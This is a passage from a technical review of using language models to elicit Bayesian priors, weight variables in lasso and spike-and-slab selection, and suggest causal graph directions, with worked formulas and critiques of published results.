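$$\hat\beta-\beta = w\,\delta+(1-w)(b-\beta).$$

The first term is the bias, which would be the same in every repetition of the study. The second averages zero and has variance $(1-w)^2\sigma^2/n$. The mean squared error is therefore

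$$\text{MSE}=w^2\delta^2+(1-w)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

Without any prior information it would be $\sigma^2/n$. The prior helps if

$$w^2\delta^2\le(2w-w^2)\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n},\qquad\text{which simplifies to}\qquad \delta^2\le 2\tau^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

If $\delta^2\le 2\tau^2$, this holds for any amount of data. Otherwise the prior helps only up to the crossover sample size,

$$n^*=\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2-2\tau^2}.$$

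Suppose the noise variance is 1, there are 20 observations and the prior center is wrong by 0.5. The table shows the results for two prior variances.

| Prior | Weight of prior | Squared bias | Variance | Mean squared error | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prior information | 0 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 95% |
| Variance 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.063 | 0.013 | 0.075 | 70% |
| Variance 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.007 | 0.035 | 0.042 | 95% |

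Both priors are centered equally far from the true value, but the narrow one raises the error by half and the wide one lowers it by a sixth. The narrow prior's crossover is $1/(0.25-0.10)$, or 6.7, so it helps with six or fewer observations and does harm with seven or more. The wide prior helps at every sample size. For a given displacement, the error is smallest when $\tau^2=\delta^2$, which here means a variance of 0.25, so a source that is wrong by 0.5 is still useful if it gives a standard deviation of 0.5.

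Using no prior information is a weak baseline for judging an elicited prior, because an analyst can also center the prior on zero, which requires no elicitation and pulls noisy estimates toward a safe value. If the true coefficient is 0.3 and the model's center is 0.8, the model's center is off by 0.5 and zero is off by only 0.3. With a prior variance of 0.25 in both cases, the mean squared error is 0.037 for the zero-centered prior and 0.042 for the model's. When the two priors have the same scale, an elicited center improves on zero only if it is closer to the true coefficient.

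When variables are correlated, a wrong prior center for one coefficient can also bias the estimate of another whose center is correct. The vector of biases is $S_nS_0^{-1}\boldsymbol\delta$, where $\boldsymbol\delta$ lists the errors of the centers and $S_0$ and $S_n$ are the prior and posterior covariance matrices.

### The scales that models give

The direction of an effect seems to be the easy part of a prior for language models to get right. In *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics*, Riegler, Hellton and colleagues (2025) asked Claude Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a ChatGPT model for priors on six predictors of heart disease and eight of concrete strength. The models got every direction right. Each model also gave two sets of priors, one moderately informative and one weakly informative, with a percentage confidence in each.

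For heart disease, all three models put 60 or 65% on the moderately informative set. Riegler and colleagues measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each prior and the estimate from the data, where lower is better. Claude's moderately informative set averaged 2.15 and its weak set 1.07, while Gemini's averaged 4.04 and 1.55, so both models preferred their worse set. ChatGPT preferred its better set, but that set was better only because its weak priors were far too wide. For concrete, the moderately informative priors from Claude and Gemini were better than their weak ones, but ChatGPT's were much too narrow. An analyst therefore can't rely on always choosing the moderately informative set or always choosing the weak one. Some of the mismatch may also come from the heart data, in which 46% of the people have the disease, far more than in the general population.

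None of these priors significantly improved predictions, because both datasets were large enough to outweigh them. *LLM-BI* (Huang, 2025) reports a similar result for an automated pipeline that uses Gemini 2.5 to turn a user's written beliefs into priors. With 100 data points, the posterior was almost the same as with priors chosen by hand. Repeating a request sometimes produced a different type of distribution for the same belief, which could have changed the posterior if there had been less data.

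In *Large Language Model-Derived Priors Can Improve Bayesian Survival Analyses*, Evans, Felland and colleagues (2025) compared two radiation schedules for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer, using data from only 28 patients. Eight had received conventional radiation and 20 had received fewer, larger doses. They estimated the hazard ratio, which is the death rate at any moment among patients still alive under the second schedule, divided by the same rate under the first. A ratio above 1 favors conventional treatment.

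Evans and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to review the literature and give a prior for this ratio, and a radiation oncologist judged the results sensible. They then fitted the survival model with each chatbot's prior, and once with a prior so wide that it had almost no influence. The four posteriors were nearly identical, each with a median hazard ratio of about 2.7 and a 97 or 98% probability that the larger doses were worse. The researchers concluded that the priors were conservative and that the choice of chatbot made no difference.

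The published numbers are inconsistent, though. On a logarithmic scale, the wide prior's posterior is centered at about 1.0 with a standard deviation of about 0.6, which shows roughly what the data contribute. Grok's informative prior is centered at 0.07 with a standard deviation of 0.093. If the data's variance of 0.36 replaces $\sigma^2/n$ in the formula for $w$, this prior should get about 98% of the weight and pull the hazard ratio down to about 1.1. The table shows the same rough calculation for all three priors.

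| Source of prior | Prior median and 95% range | Reported posterior median | Posterior median implied by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.54 (0.85 to 2.77) | 2.74 | about 1.7 |
| Gemini | 1.10 (0.77 to 1.57) | 2.68 | about 1.2 |
| Grok | 1.07 (0.89 to 1.28) | 2.71 | about 1.1 |

The software may never have applied the informative priors as described. If it had, the probability that the larger doses were worse would have fallen to around 85% with the priors from Gemini and Grok, and the choice of chatbot would have mattered a great deal. The apparent agreement therefore does not support the priors.

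Evans and colleagues also defend the approach in principle. They argue that human experts disagree with one another, and that an oncologist can check a finished prior more quickly than produce one. The second argument is reasonable for the center of a prior, but the scale is much harder to check by eye. An oncologist who approves a hazard ratio "around 1.1" may not realize that Grok's prior outweighs the data from 28 patients.

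### An audit against stronger competitors

Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, ran the most thorough test of such priors, using the formulas above as the reference. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 and the much smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for a mean, a standard deviation and a one-sentence reason for each coefficient. They usually asked three times and merged the replies into one normal distribution per coefficient. Then they drew a small random training set from each dataset, fitted the regression with each competing prior, and measured prediction error on the remaining rows. They repeated this 100 times for each training size, with the same random splits for every prior.

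Zou and Liu's important change was to include, besides the standard normal prior, classical methods that also center the coefficients on zero but estimate the scale from the data, using either one scale for all coefficients or a separate one for each. The four regression benchmarks were disease progression in people with diabetes, house prices in California, a semi-artificial version of the California data with known true coefficients, and recent house sales in New York. The table gives the typical prediction error with 20 training rows.

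| Benchmark | Standard normal prior | Best classical prior | Elicited prior | Change from best classical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, semi-artificial | 0.714 | 0.714 | 0.691 | −3.2% |
| Diabetes | 0.972 | 0.852 | 0.846 | −0.8% |
| New York | 1.125 | 1.074 | 1.011 | −5.8% |
| California, real | 2.193 | 1.726 | 2.162 | +25% |

The elicited prior outperforms the standard normal prior in all four comparisons. On the diabetes data it lowers the error by 13%, but a classical method that uses no knowledge of diabetes achieves nearly all of that reduction. Capstick and colleagues' uninformative baseline priors all had a fixed, fairly wide scale, so an unknown part of AutoElicit's gains over them may have come from a more suitable scale rather than from medical knowledge.

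The heavy loss on the real California data comes from a few extreme districts. Errors of around 2 are about twice the standard deviation of the outcome, so even the best classical prior did worse on average than always predicting the mean price. When Zou and Liu left out test rows far outside the range of the training data, the elicited prior had the lowest error, at 0.686, compared with 0.722 for the prior that had done best on the full test set. That prior was also the worst of the main priors at recovering the coefficients. The choice of prior therefore depends on whether an analyst wants to predict prices in unusual districts or learn how income affects prices.

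The New York result is the strongest evidence in favor of elicitation. The data are 1,434 house sales that the city recorded between May 20 and June 30, 2026. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which supplied the priors, has a documented knowledge cutoff of January 2025, so it can't have memorized the sales. Its prior cut the coefficient error by about a quarter compared with the best classical prior. The gain in prediction shrank from 5.8% with 20 training rows to 2.2% with 50, and disappeared by 100. The model may well have relied on older facts about New York prices, which are the kind of knowledge an analyst wants from it.

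Zou and Liu also invented three problems with outcomes that follow known formulas, such as the pressure drop in a pipe. The prompts described the setting but not the formula. Gemini got the sign of every relevant coefficient right and gave every irrelevant variable a mean of exactly zero, but its magnitudes were inaccurate. The priors lowered the error by 5% and 7% on two problems and made no clear difference on the third. When the researchers hid the variable names on their other datasets, both models gave means at or near zero, so the useful information evidently comes from what the variables are.

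Four benchmarks is a small sample, and researchers can choose benchmarks that suit their method. Zou and Liu therefore wrote a selection rule before looking at any further candidates and used it to pick datasets from public collections. This produced 18 new problems, all with priors from Gemini. With 20 training rows, the elicited prior beat the best classical prior by 1.7 to 7.4% on six problems, including concrete strength, building energy efficiency and bicycle rentals. The two priors performed about equally on eight problems, and the elicited prior was 9 to 57% worse on the other four.

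The losses were much larger than the gains. Across the 18 problems, the elicited prior raised the error by 4.8% on average. Two of the four failures, including the one with the 57% loss, were on artificial datasets whose descriptions do not match the process that generated the numbers. Without those two, the average increase was 0.9%.

This comparison is demanding because Zou and Liu picked the best classical prior for each problem after seeing the results, whereas an analyst has to choose in advance. The elicited prior had lower error than the standard normal prior on 14 of the 18 problems. A larger model might also do better. On breast cancer diagnoses, Claude's prior improved the predictions and Gemini's made them worse.

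### A variable's effect alone and with the others held fixed

A regression coefficient is the effect of a variable with the others held fixed. Much of the displacement in the audit occurred because the models' answers were closer to the effect of each variable on its own.

Suppose larger houses have more rooms, with a correlation of 0.8 between floor area and number of rooms. Suppose also that the true coefficients are 0.7 for area and −0.1 for rooms, because buyers slightly dislike having the same space cut into smaller rooms. If an analyst looks only at rooms and prices, houses with more rooms cost more, since they are usually bigger. The slope for rooms alone is

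$$-0.1+0.8\times0.7=0.46.$$

If a model answers 0.46, that number is true of the housing market, but as a prior center for the coefficient it has the wrong sign and is off by 0.56.

On the diabetes data, the models' prior means had a correlation of 0.89 to 0.97 with the slopes for each variable alone, but only 0.44 to 0.61 with the regression coefficients. On the semi-artificial California data, the difference between single-variable slopes and regression coefficients accounted for 97% of the Gemini prior's squared displacement. Zou and Liu make this claim firmly only for California, where the variables are strongly correlated, because the corresponding estimate for diabetes was unstable. Averaging answers from the two companies' models doesn't remove the error, since both give single-variable slopes in place of regression coefficients.

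The wording of a prompt can encourage the mistake. In an example prompt from AutoElicit, each prior is to be "based on the correlation between each feature and target", which is close to a request for each feature's effect on its own. Better wording may not prevent it. Zou and Liu gave Gemini the full table of correlations and told it to hold the other variables fixed, but on the real California data its answers still followed the effects of single variables.

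They also tried converting the answers with algebra, since one kind of effect can be calculated from the other using the correlations. This made predictions worse on all four benchmarks, probably because the conversion magnifies small errors. In the house example, the slopes for each variable alone are 0.62 for area and 0.46 for rooms. If a model rounds both to 0.5, the conversion returns 0.28 for both coefficients instead of 0.7 and −0.1. It turns errors of 0.12 and 0.04 into errors of 0.42 and 0.38.

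The unconverted answers still have some value. Single-variable slopes that Zou and Liu estimated from the 20 training rows were 7 to 13% worse as prior centers than the model's answers on all four benchmarks. Slopes from the full datasets, which an analyst with 20 rows wouldn't have, were better than the model's answers on two of the four. An analyst can therefore get information of roughly that quality from the model without more data, as long as they don't mistake the answers for estimates of the regression coefficients.

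### Three ways to limit the damage

An analyst can't compute the crossover sample size in a real study, because it depends on the unknown true coefficient. But the data give some indication of whether the prior is centered in the right place, and Zou and Liu tested three ways of using that indication.

The first keeps the model's centers, discards its standard deviations and estimates one prior scale from the data. For $p$ uncorrelated variables, the estimate is

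$$\hat\tau^2=\max\left(0,\ \frac1p\sum_{j=1}^{p}(b_j-m_j)^2-\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\right).$$

The sum measures how far the elicited centers $m_j$ lie from the data estimates $b_j$. Some of that distance is sampling noise, so the formula subtracts the expected amount. In the earlier example, where $\sigma^2/n$ is 0.05, an average squared distance of 0.30 gives a prior variance of 0.25, which is ideal. If the average is 0.04, the prior variance is zero, and the posterior is the same as the model's answer.

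To measure the protection, Zou and Liu used a stress test with random true coefficients, so that the variable names were misleading. They scored predictions by log-loss, which penalizes giving low probability to what happened. With 20 observations, Claude's prior with its own scales was worse than the standard normal prior by 0.095, and estimating the scale cut this to 0.023. The prior with the estimated scale was no worse, though, than a wider zero-centered prior with variance 4. On the three benchmarks where the elicited centers were good, predictions were 0.5 to 2.5% worse with the estimated scale than with the model's own.

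The robust mixture hedges between an elicited prior and a vague one centered on zero. The analyst gives the elicited prior a starting weight $\pi$ and then updates it:

$$\pi'=\frac{\pi E_1}{\pi E_1+(1-\pi)E_0},$$

where $E_1$ and $E_0$ are the probabilities of the observed data under the elicited and the vague prior. If the two start with equal weight and the data are nine times as probable under the vague prior, the elicited prior's weight falls to 10%. In the stress test the mixture reduced the harm to 0.010. It could not remove it, because with so few observations the misleading prior still kept about 54% of the weight on average. On the diabetes and New York data, the mixture kept 88 and 92% of the best elicited prior's gain over the standard normal prior.

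The third protection is a hard trust gate, which accepts or rejects the elicited prior as a whole. The analyst first estimates the coefficients $\hat\beta$ with a standard normal prior and accepts the model's centers $m$ if

$$\lVert m-\hat\beta\rVert\le\lVert\hat\beta\rVert,$$

where the bars denote the length of a list of numbers, the square root of the sum of their squares. The gate thus accepts the elicited centers if they are at least as close to the data's estimates as zero is. Otherwise the analyst keeps the standard normal prior. In the stress test, the gate rejected misleading priors 91% of the time.

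The gate did less well on the 18 new problems. In the Air Quality dataset, two variables almost determine the outcome, so the true coefficients are large, with a length of about 1.9. A harmful elicited prior with a displacement of 1.05 passed the gate in every split. The gate also usually accepted a harmful prior on a dataset about votes. Zou and Liu had decided beforehand that the gate should never accept a prior more than 5% worse than the standard normal, and it failed this criterion twice.

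The next table shows the change in prediction error relative to the best classical prior on four of the problems, with 20 training rows. The figures for the mixture and the gate are calculated from ratios that Zou and Liu published, so their last digits are approximate.

| Problem | Model's own scale | Scale from data | Robust mixture | Trust gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy efficiency of buildings | −7.4% | −1.5% | −1.4% | −6.0% |
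| Artificial data on throat cancer | −2.9% | +4.4% | +4.4% | +10.6% |
| Air Quality | +17.5% | +4.3% | +4.4% | +17.5% |
| Artificial data on pollen | +57.4% | +1.9% | +1.5% | +1.3% |

The gate accepted the bad prior for air quality and nearly always rejected the good one for throat cancer. The mixture avoids the worst losses but gives up most of the gain on energy efficiency. Zou and Liu prefer the mixture because its error was never more than 7.5% above that of the best alternative, while the gate's was up to 13.9% above. That comparison covered only the standard normal prior, the elicited prior, the mixture and the gate. On an artificial heart disease dataset, the mixture was the best of these four but still about 9% worse than the best classical prior.

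These protections apply to predictions, but an analyst interpreting the coefficients also needs trustworthy intervals. With 20 training rows, 90% intervals from the standard normal prior contained 90 to 94% of the true coefficients on the four regression benchmarks. With centers and scales elicited from the models, coverage was 60 to 81%. Estimating the scale from the data instead lowered coverage on three of the four benchmarks, to as little as 33% on the real California data. The estimated scale is sometimes close to zero by chance, and the posterior then gives a narrow interval around the elicited center, even if that center is wrong.

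## Importance weights for selecting variables

A cancer study may measure 1,500 genes in 130 patients, although only a few of them help distinguish tumor types. With more variables than patients, a regression can fit the data perfectly in infinitely many ways, and most of those fits predict badly for new patients. The analyst therefore has to choose a few relevant variables, which is difficult because even if none of the 1,500 genes mattered, about 75 would pass a significance test at the 5% level by chance.

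A language model can help select variables by scoring how relevant each one is likely to be. This is easier than specifying a prior on the size of every coefficient, because the scores only need to rank the variables roughly by importance.

### Choosing from names alone

Jeong, Lipton and Ravikumar (2024), in *LLM-Select*, gave models only the names of the variables and a description of the outcome. They asked the model to score each variable separately between 0 and 1, to rank the whole list, or to build up a set one variable at a time, with feedback after each step on how well the set predicted the outcome. They then trained a regression on the top variables.

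On 14 datasets with about 10 to 70 variables each, the 30% of variables that GPT-4 scored highest predicted about as well as those chosen by standard methods that used the data. All three ways of asking for scores worked similarly well. Memorization can't explain the whole result, because four of the datasets appeared after the models' training data ended. On one of these, about YouTube, GPT-4's scores beat the best standard method. The much smaller Llama-2 7B also did well on the YouTube data, but it performed close to random on basketball data. GPT-4's selections still performed well on census and hospital datasets with about 3,000 variables.

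A model that scores variables separately can't account for redundancy, so two lab tests that measure the same thing will both score highly. The same focus on single variables shifted the priors in Zou and Liu's audit, but it seems to have done less harm here, probably because a redundant variable matters little if the list also includes other useful ones.

A variable's name also contains no information about how researchers collected the data. Age predicts heart failure in general, but not in a study that recruited only 70-year-olds. An analyst who selects variables by name alone never checks the choice against the data.

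### Turning scores into penalties

Zhang, Sagan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Lasso*, combine the scores with the data. They start from the lasso, a regression that penalizes large coefficients and sets many of them to exactly zero, which removes those variables from the model. They then give each variable its own weight in the penalty:

$$\min_{\beta}\ \frac12\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_i-\beta_0-x_i^\top\beta\right)^2+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{p}w_j\,|\beta_j|.$$

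The first sum measures how badly the regression fits the outcomes $y_i$. The number $\lambda$ sets the overall penalty, and $w_j$ is the weight for variable $j$. If every weight is 1, this is the plain lasso. A lower weight makes a variable easier to keep.

The effect is easiest to see when the variables are orthonormal, meaning uncorrelated and scaled so that the squares of each one sum to 1. The problem then splits into a separate one for each variable. If $b_j$ is the raw estimate without any penalty, the solution is

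$$\hat\beta_j=\operatorname{sign}(b_j)\,\max\left(|b_j|-\lambda w_j,\ 0\right),$$

so the penalty pulls each estimate toward zero by $\lambda w_j$ and deletes it if it gets there. Let $\lambda$ be 0.1. Suppose a real variable has a raw estimate of 0.30, and a noise variable has one of 0.12 by chance.

| Variable | Raw estimate | Weight | Reduction | Final coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.30 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
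| Real | 0.30 | 4 | 0.40 | 0 (deleted) |
| Noise | 0.12 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Noise | 0.12 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Noise | 0.12 | 2 | 0.20 | 0 (deleted) |

The plain lasso keeps the real variable and barely keeps the noise variable. Good advice, such as a weight of 2 for the noise variable, would remove the noise. Bad advice, with a weight of 4 for the real variable and 0.5 for the noise variable, removes the real variable and makes the noise coefficient 3.5 times as large as under the plain lasso. Other noise variables that are correlated with the removed variable can also take over part of its effect.

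In their cancer experiments, Zhang and colleagues asked the model for a penalty between 0.1 and 1 for each gene, with a short reason. In one version, the program first looked up relevant entries in OMIM, a database of genes and diseases. The researchers told the model not to include "disclaimers about lacking full data", so it gave a number and a reason even for an unfamiliar gene.

To test what happens when the scores are meaningless, the researchers took a lymphoma dataset with 1,592 genes and replaced the names of 800 of them with random strings. GPT-4o still scored the strings. It gave one of them, PC6LOW, an importance of 0.5 and said it was a gene involved in regulating the cell cycle. Selecting genes directly by score, as in LLM-Select, was noticeably worse than selecting them at random, but LLM-Lasso remained about as accurate as the plain lasso. Models can also invent genes themselves.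 *When Stability Fails* (2026) reports that models asked to pick genes from a table of results sometimes returned identifiers that weren't in the table.

### Letting the data decide how far to trust the scores

LLM-Lasso was robust to the fake genes because it can ignore the model's scores. It raises each of the model's penalties $v_j$ to a power $\eta$, giving $w_j=v_j^{\eta}$. If the penalties are 4 and 0.5, as in the example, $\eta=1$ leaves them unchanged, $\eta=2$ moves them further apart, to 16 and 0.25, and $\eta=0$ makes both 1, so the scores have no effect.

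The program chooses $\eta$ by cross-validation. It divides the training patients into five groups, fits the lasso on four and measures the error on the fifth, then repeats this until every group has been the test group. It does this for each candidate value of $\eta$ and keeps the value with the lowest error.

LLM-Lasso can't have a higher cross-validation error than the plain lasso, since $\eta=0$ is one of the candidates, but this doesn't guarantee that it will do as well on new patients, as Zhang and colleagues imply when they conclude that it can never do worse. In one lymphoma task, the training half contained 65 patients, so classifying one patient differently shifts the error rate by 1.5 percentage points, which may be enough to change the chosen $\eta$. *LLM Sparsity Prior for Robust Feature Selection* (Skinner, Guo and Li, 2026) raises this objection and argues that noise in cross-validation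 can make the method rely too heavily on bad scores. The method also applies one $\eta$ to all the scores, so it can't rely on those for well-studied genes and ignore the invented ones.

The possible damage also depends on how much the weights can differ. In the cancer experiments, Zhang and colleagues added 2 to every penalty, which gave values from 2.1 to 3, and then raised them to the power $\eta$. In two of the three tasks $\eta$ could not exceed 1, so the least favored gene's penalty was at most 1.4 times the most favored gene's. In the third task the limit was 4, which allows a ratio of 4.2. Even with these modest differences, LLM-Lasso with the OMIM entries made fewer errors than the plain lasso and used fewer genes. The lymphoma data were unpublished, so the models can't have memorized them.

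Four of the LLM-Lasso researchers later stated the guarantee more carefully. *Learning When to Trust LLM Priors* (Zhang, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) describes Statsformer, which fits several types of model with and without the scores and averages them, with weights based on how well each predicts held-out data. Its error is guaranteed to be no higher than that of the best such average, "up to statistical error". That statistical error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so it is largest in the small studies where analysts most want help.

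Statsformer nonetheless did about as well as the same method without scores when the researchers inverted the scores to favor irrelevant variables. With unaltered scores from OpenAI's o3, it cut the error rate by 26% on a leukemia dataset with 189 patients and 1,000 genes, but by only 4% on a lung cancer dataset and not at all on the Nomao dataset. All eight test datasets are public, so some of the scores may reflect published analyses of the same data.

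A program can also use validation results to adjust the language model's influence during the search for variables. In *An LLM-in-the-loop RL Framework for Bioinformatics Feature Selection* (2026), the program gives the model's advice less weight if that advice repeatedly conflicts with the validation results. Those results are noisy too when there are few patients.

### Scores as prior probabilities

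Skinner and colleagues' remedy, the LLM Sparsity Prior, builds on a Bayesian method known as spike-and-slab. Each variable is either out of the model, with a coefficient of zero (the spike), or in it, with a coefficient from a wide distribution (the slab). Analysts usually give every variable the same prior probability of being in. The sparsity prior shifts this probability according to the language model's score $w_j$, a whole number from 1 to 5 where 5 means most relevant:

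$$\theta_j=s\,\frac{w_j^{\eta}}{\frac1p\sum_{k=1}^{p}w_k^{\eta}},$$

where $\theta_j$ is the probability for variable $j$, $s$ is the average probability and $\eta$ again controls the influence of the scores.

Suppose there are 1,000 variables, $s$ is 2%, and the model gives 100 variables a score of 5 and the rest a score of 1. With $\eta=0$, every variable has a 2% prior probability of being included. With $\eta=2$, the probability is 14.7% for the high-scoring variables and 0.6% for the low-scoring ones. For a high-scoring variable to become more likely to be included than excluded, the data must be about six times as probable with the variable as without it. For a low-scoring variable, the data must be about 170 times as probable, so it can still be included if the evidence is strong. Its score then doesn't shrink its coefficient, whereas a lasso weight would.

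A further prior, on $\eta$, lets the data reduce the influence of the scores. It puts half the probability on $\eta=0$ and spreads the other half over ten positive values. Suppose the data clearly support four variables in the example. That evidence favors $\eta=2$ over $\eta=0$ by a factor of about 1,800 if all four have a score of 5, but favors $\eta=0$ over $\eta=2$ by a factor of about 390 if all four have a score of 1. The spike-and-slab version averages over the values of $\eta$ instead of choosing one.

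Alexander and Mortveit (2026), in *A Mathematical Optimization Approach for Expert-Informed Bayesian Best Subset Selection*, propose a similar use of probabilities from human experts, but they have not yet published empirical results.

Skinner and colleagues tested their method on simulated data with 1,000 correlated variables, 20 of which had a true coefficient of 1. They graded each set of scores by its agreement with the truth, where 1 is perfect, 0.5 is random and 0 is exactly backward. With 100 observations and no scores, spike-and-slab had a total coefficient error of 29.8, worse than the 20 that would result from setting every coefficient to zero. Adding accurate scores (0.90) through the sparsity prior reduced the error to about a quarter of its original value. With random scores, the error stayed within 0.1 of the error without scores. When agreement was 0.70 or lower, LLM-Lasso's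 error was up to 1.64 times that of the plain lasso.

The next table shows how often each method included a variable when agreement was 0.70. The last two columns are rough totals calculated from the published rates and the simulation's rule for assigning scores. The spike-and-slab lasso is a faster method related to spike-and-slab.

| Method | Noise variable with score 5 | Real variable with score 1 | Real variables included (of 20) | Noise variables included (of 980) |
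|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain lasso | 7% | 90% | 18 | 69 |
| LLM-Lasso | 36% | 0% | 15 | 43 |
| Spike-and-slab | 1.5% | 27% | 5 | 15 |
| Spike-and-slab with sparsity prior | 3.4% | 20% | 7 | 13 |
| Spike-and-slab lasso | 0.7% | 48% | 10 | 7 |
| Spike-and-slab lasso with sparsity prior | 0.9% | 57% | 14 | 4 |

LLM-Lasso selected none of the real variables that had the lowest score, while the plain lasso selected nine in ten of them. Even with mediocre scores, though, LLM-Lasso included fewer noise variables overall. Both versions of the sparsity prior selected more real variables and fewer noise variables in total.

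This comparison used an aggressive form of LLM-Lasso. With scores from 1 to 5 and $\eta$ up to 10, one variable's penalty could be almost ten million times another's, compared with a maximum of 4.2 times in the cancer experiments. Skinner and colleagues describe their method as robust to misleading scores, but they tested it only on sets that mixed good scores with confident mistakes. None of the simulated sets was worse than random overall, and unlike the Statsformer researchers, they did not test inverted scores.

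### Predicting kidney injury

Skinner and colleagues also used unpublished records of heart surgery patients to predict the rise in creatinine, a sign of kidney injury. They studied five groups of 163 to 265 patients, with more than 1,000 variables each, and GPT-5.2 supplied the scores. The table gives the mean squared prediction error, multiplied by 100.

| Patient group | Spike-and-slab | With scores | Spike-and-slab lasso | With scores |
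|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 80 | 4.34 | 4.11 | 3.81 | 3.79 |
| Female smokers | 8.00 | 7.31 | 7.17 | 7.04 |
| Black men | 6.83 | 6.29 | 6.31 | 6.29 |
| Liver disease | 3.66 | 3.63 | 3.49 | 3.61 |
| Immunocompromised | 17.57 | 17.17 | 14.30 | 13.71 |

The model's scores lowered the error of spike-and-slab in all five groups, by 5% on average. But the spike-and-slab lasso without scores had a lower error than spike-and-slab with them in four of the five groups, so the choice of statistical method mattered more than the scores. Adding scores to the spike-and-slab lasso reduced its error by less than 1% on average, which fits the pattern in Zou and Liu's audit.

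Asking GPT-5.2 directly for inclusion probabilities instead of scores from 1 to 5 raised the error of spike-and-slab in every group, by almost half for Black men. The scores were more robust. Across 25 sets of scores from five different prompts, spike-and-slab with the sparsity prior beat the plain version 24 times in the group over 80. But some of the knowledge in the scores came from the researchers. For example, their main prompt capped scores at 3 for measurements from the first 12 hours after surgery and allowed the full range only for the latest measurements.

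The scores also changed which variables the method selected. The probability that blood transfusion during surgery belongs in the model rose from 2.5% to 60%. Skinner and colleagues count this as a success because published studies link transfusions to kidney injury. But GPT-5.2 probably gave transfusion a score of 4 because of that same literature, so the agreement is weak confirmation.

Better predictions don't show that the right variables were selected either. In *Mamba-SSM with LLM Reasoning for Feature Selection* (2026), a language model filtered a list of candidate genes for breast cancer. The genes it kept predicted slightly better than those chosen by a simple statistical method, but they included only 37.5% of the known breast cancer genes. LLM-Lasso was highly accurate on one lymphoma task with scores from OpenAI's o1, yet many of the genes it relied on had little connection to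 the literature on the disease. Gene expression levels often rise and fall together, so a gene with no role in a disease can help predict it by tracking one that has a role. This matters little for a diagnostic test, but it could lead researchers looking for drug targets to the wrong gene.

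## Causal graphs built with model advice

A list of good predictors is enough for a diagnostic test, but estimating the effect of changing a variable also requires a causal graph. Nafar and colleagues took the arrows from published networks and asked language models only for the probabilities. Other researchers ask models for the arrows themselves, because they often can't determine them from data.

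### What data can't settle

Suppose two standardized variables, X and Y, have a correlation of 0.5. X may cause Y, with each extra unit of X adding 0.5 to Y, or Y may cause X with an effect of the same size. If the noise is normally distributed, both explanations imply the same distribution of data, so no sample is large enough to tell them apart. *When Should Semantic Priors Enter Partially-Identified Causal Discovery?* (Mohsin, Bin Ather and colleagues, 2026) proves that any rule that uses only the data must be wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases, so no such rule does better than a coin flip in the worst case.

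A third variable sometimes helps an analyst work out which way the arrows in a causal graph point. Rain and a lawn sprinkler both make the grass wet. If the sprinkler runs on a random timer, the two are unrelated overall, but if the grass is wet and it hasn't rained, the sprinkler must have been on. From this pattern, the analyst can infer that both arrows point at the grass. Other patterns fit several graphs. For example, if A and C are correlated but become independent once the analyst holds B fixed, the true graph could be A → B → C, A ← B ← C or A ← B → C.

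The PC algorithm, a standard method for finding causal graphs, works from such patterns. It starts by connecting every pair of variables. It then tests each pair for independence while holding various other variables fixed, and deletes the connection if any test finds independence. Next, it adds the arrowheads that patterns like the wet grass require, and any that follow from those. It leaves the remaining connections without a direction.

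Extra assumptions, such as that the noise is not normally distributed, can determine the direction of more arrows, but these assumptions may be wrong. With small samples, even a direction that the data could determine in principle may change from one sample to the next. In Mohsin and colleagues' simulations, 37 to 49% of the connections in the fitted graphs had either no direction or an unstable one.

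### The cost of one reversed arrow

Let X be the amount of training a worker receives, M the worker's skill and Y the wage, all standardized. Training raises skill by 0.6, and skill raises the wage by 0.5. Training also raises the wage directly by 0.2, perhaps because it comes with a certificate. The total effect of training on the wage is

$$0.2 + 0.6\times0.5 = 0.5.$$

An analyst with the right graph doesn't adjust for skill, because training raises wages partly by raising skill. Suppose the analyst instead relies on a language model's answer that skill causes training, which is plausible because employers may prefer to train their best workers. In the resulting graph, skill affects both training and wages, so the analyst adjusts for it and reports an effect of 0.2.

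A larger study doesn't correct the mistake. With 10,000 workers, the 95% interval would run from about 0.18 to 0.22. Independence tests can't detect it either, because all three variables are directly connected, so every causal order fits the data equally well.

| Order of causation | Adjust for skill? | Effect of training on the wage |
|---|---|---|
| Training, skill, wage (true) | No | 0.5 |
| Training, wage, skill | No | 0.5 |
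| Skill, training, wage | Yes | 0.2 |
| Any order with the wage before training | Not applicable | 0 |

If the model had reversed the arrow from skill to wage instead, the analyst would still have reported 0.5. Mohsin and colleagues prove more generally that, for any number of reversed arrows, the estimated effect stays correct in some cases and changes in others, and that the error has no upper limit unless the effects themselves are limited. Counting wrong arrows therefore gives only a rough idea of how wrong an estimate will be. *Selecting valid adjustment sets with uncertain causal graphs* (2025) adds that an analyst who chooses adjustment variables from a wrong graph may never notice the problem.

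### Indirect and reversed causes

Researchers usually score a proposed graph by its F1, which is

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN},$$

where $TP$ is the number of correct arrows, $FP$ is the number of proposed arrows that are not in the true graph, and $FN$ is the number of true arrows that the proposal misses. A perfect graph scores 1. If the true graph has eight arrows and a model proposes ten, of which six are correct, F1 is $12/(12+4+2)$, or 0.67. A reversed arrow counts as two errors, because it adds a false arrow and misses a true one.

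Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026), in *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, put about 2.5 million questions to 12 open-weight models. Each question asked whether one variable in a published graph directly causes another. In one of their examples, exposure to a virus leads to infection, which leads to a positive test. Exposure causes the positive test only indirectly, so the graph has no arrow between the two.

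The models accepted 40% of such indirect causes as direct ones. They also accepted 36% of true arrows when reversed and 28% of the other pairs without an arrow. Most of these wrong answers had a stated confidence of at least 80%, and wrong answers tended to have higher stated confidence than correct ones. Agreement among several models or prompts was a better guide to correctness than stated confidence, though the advantage was not statistically significant.

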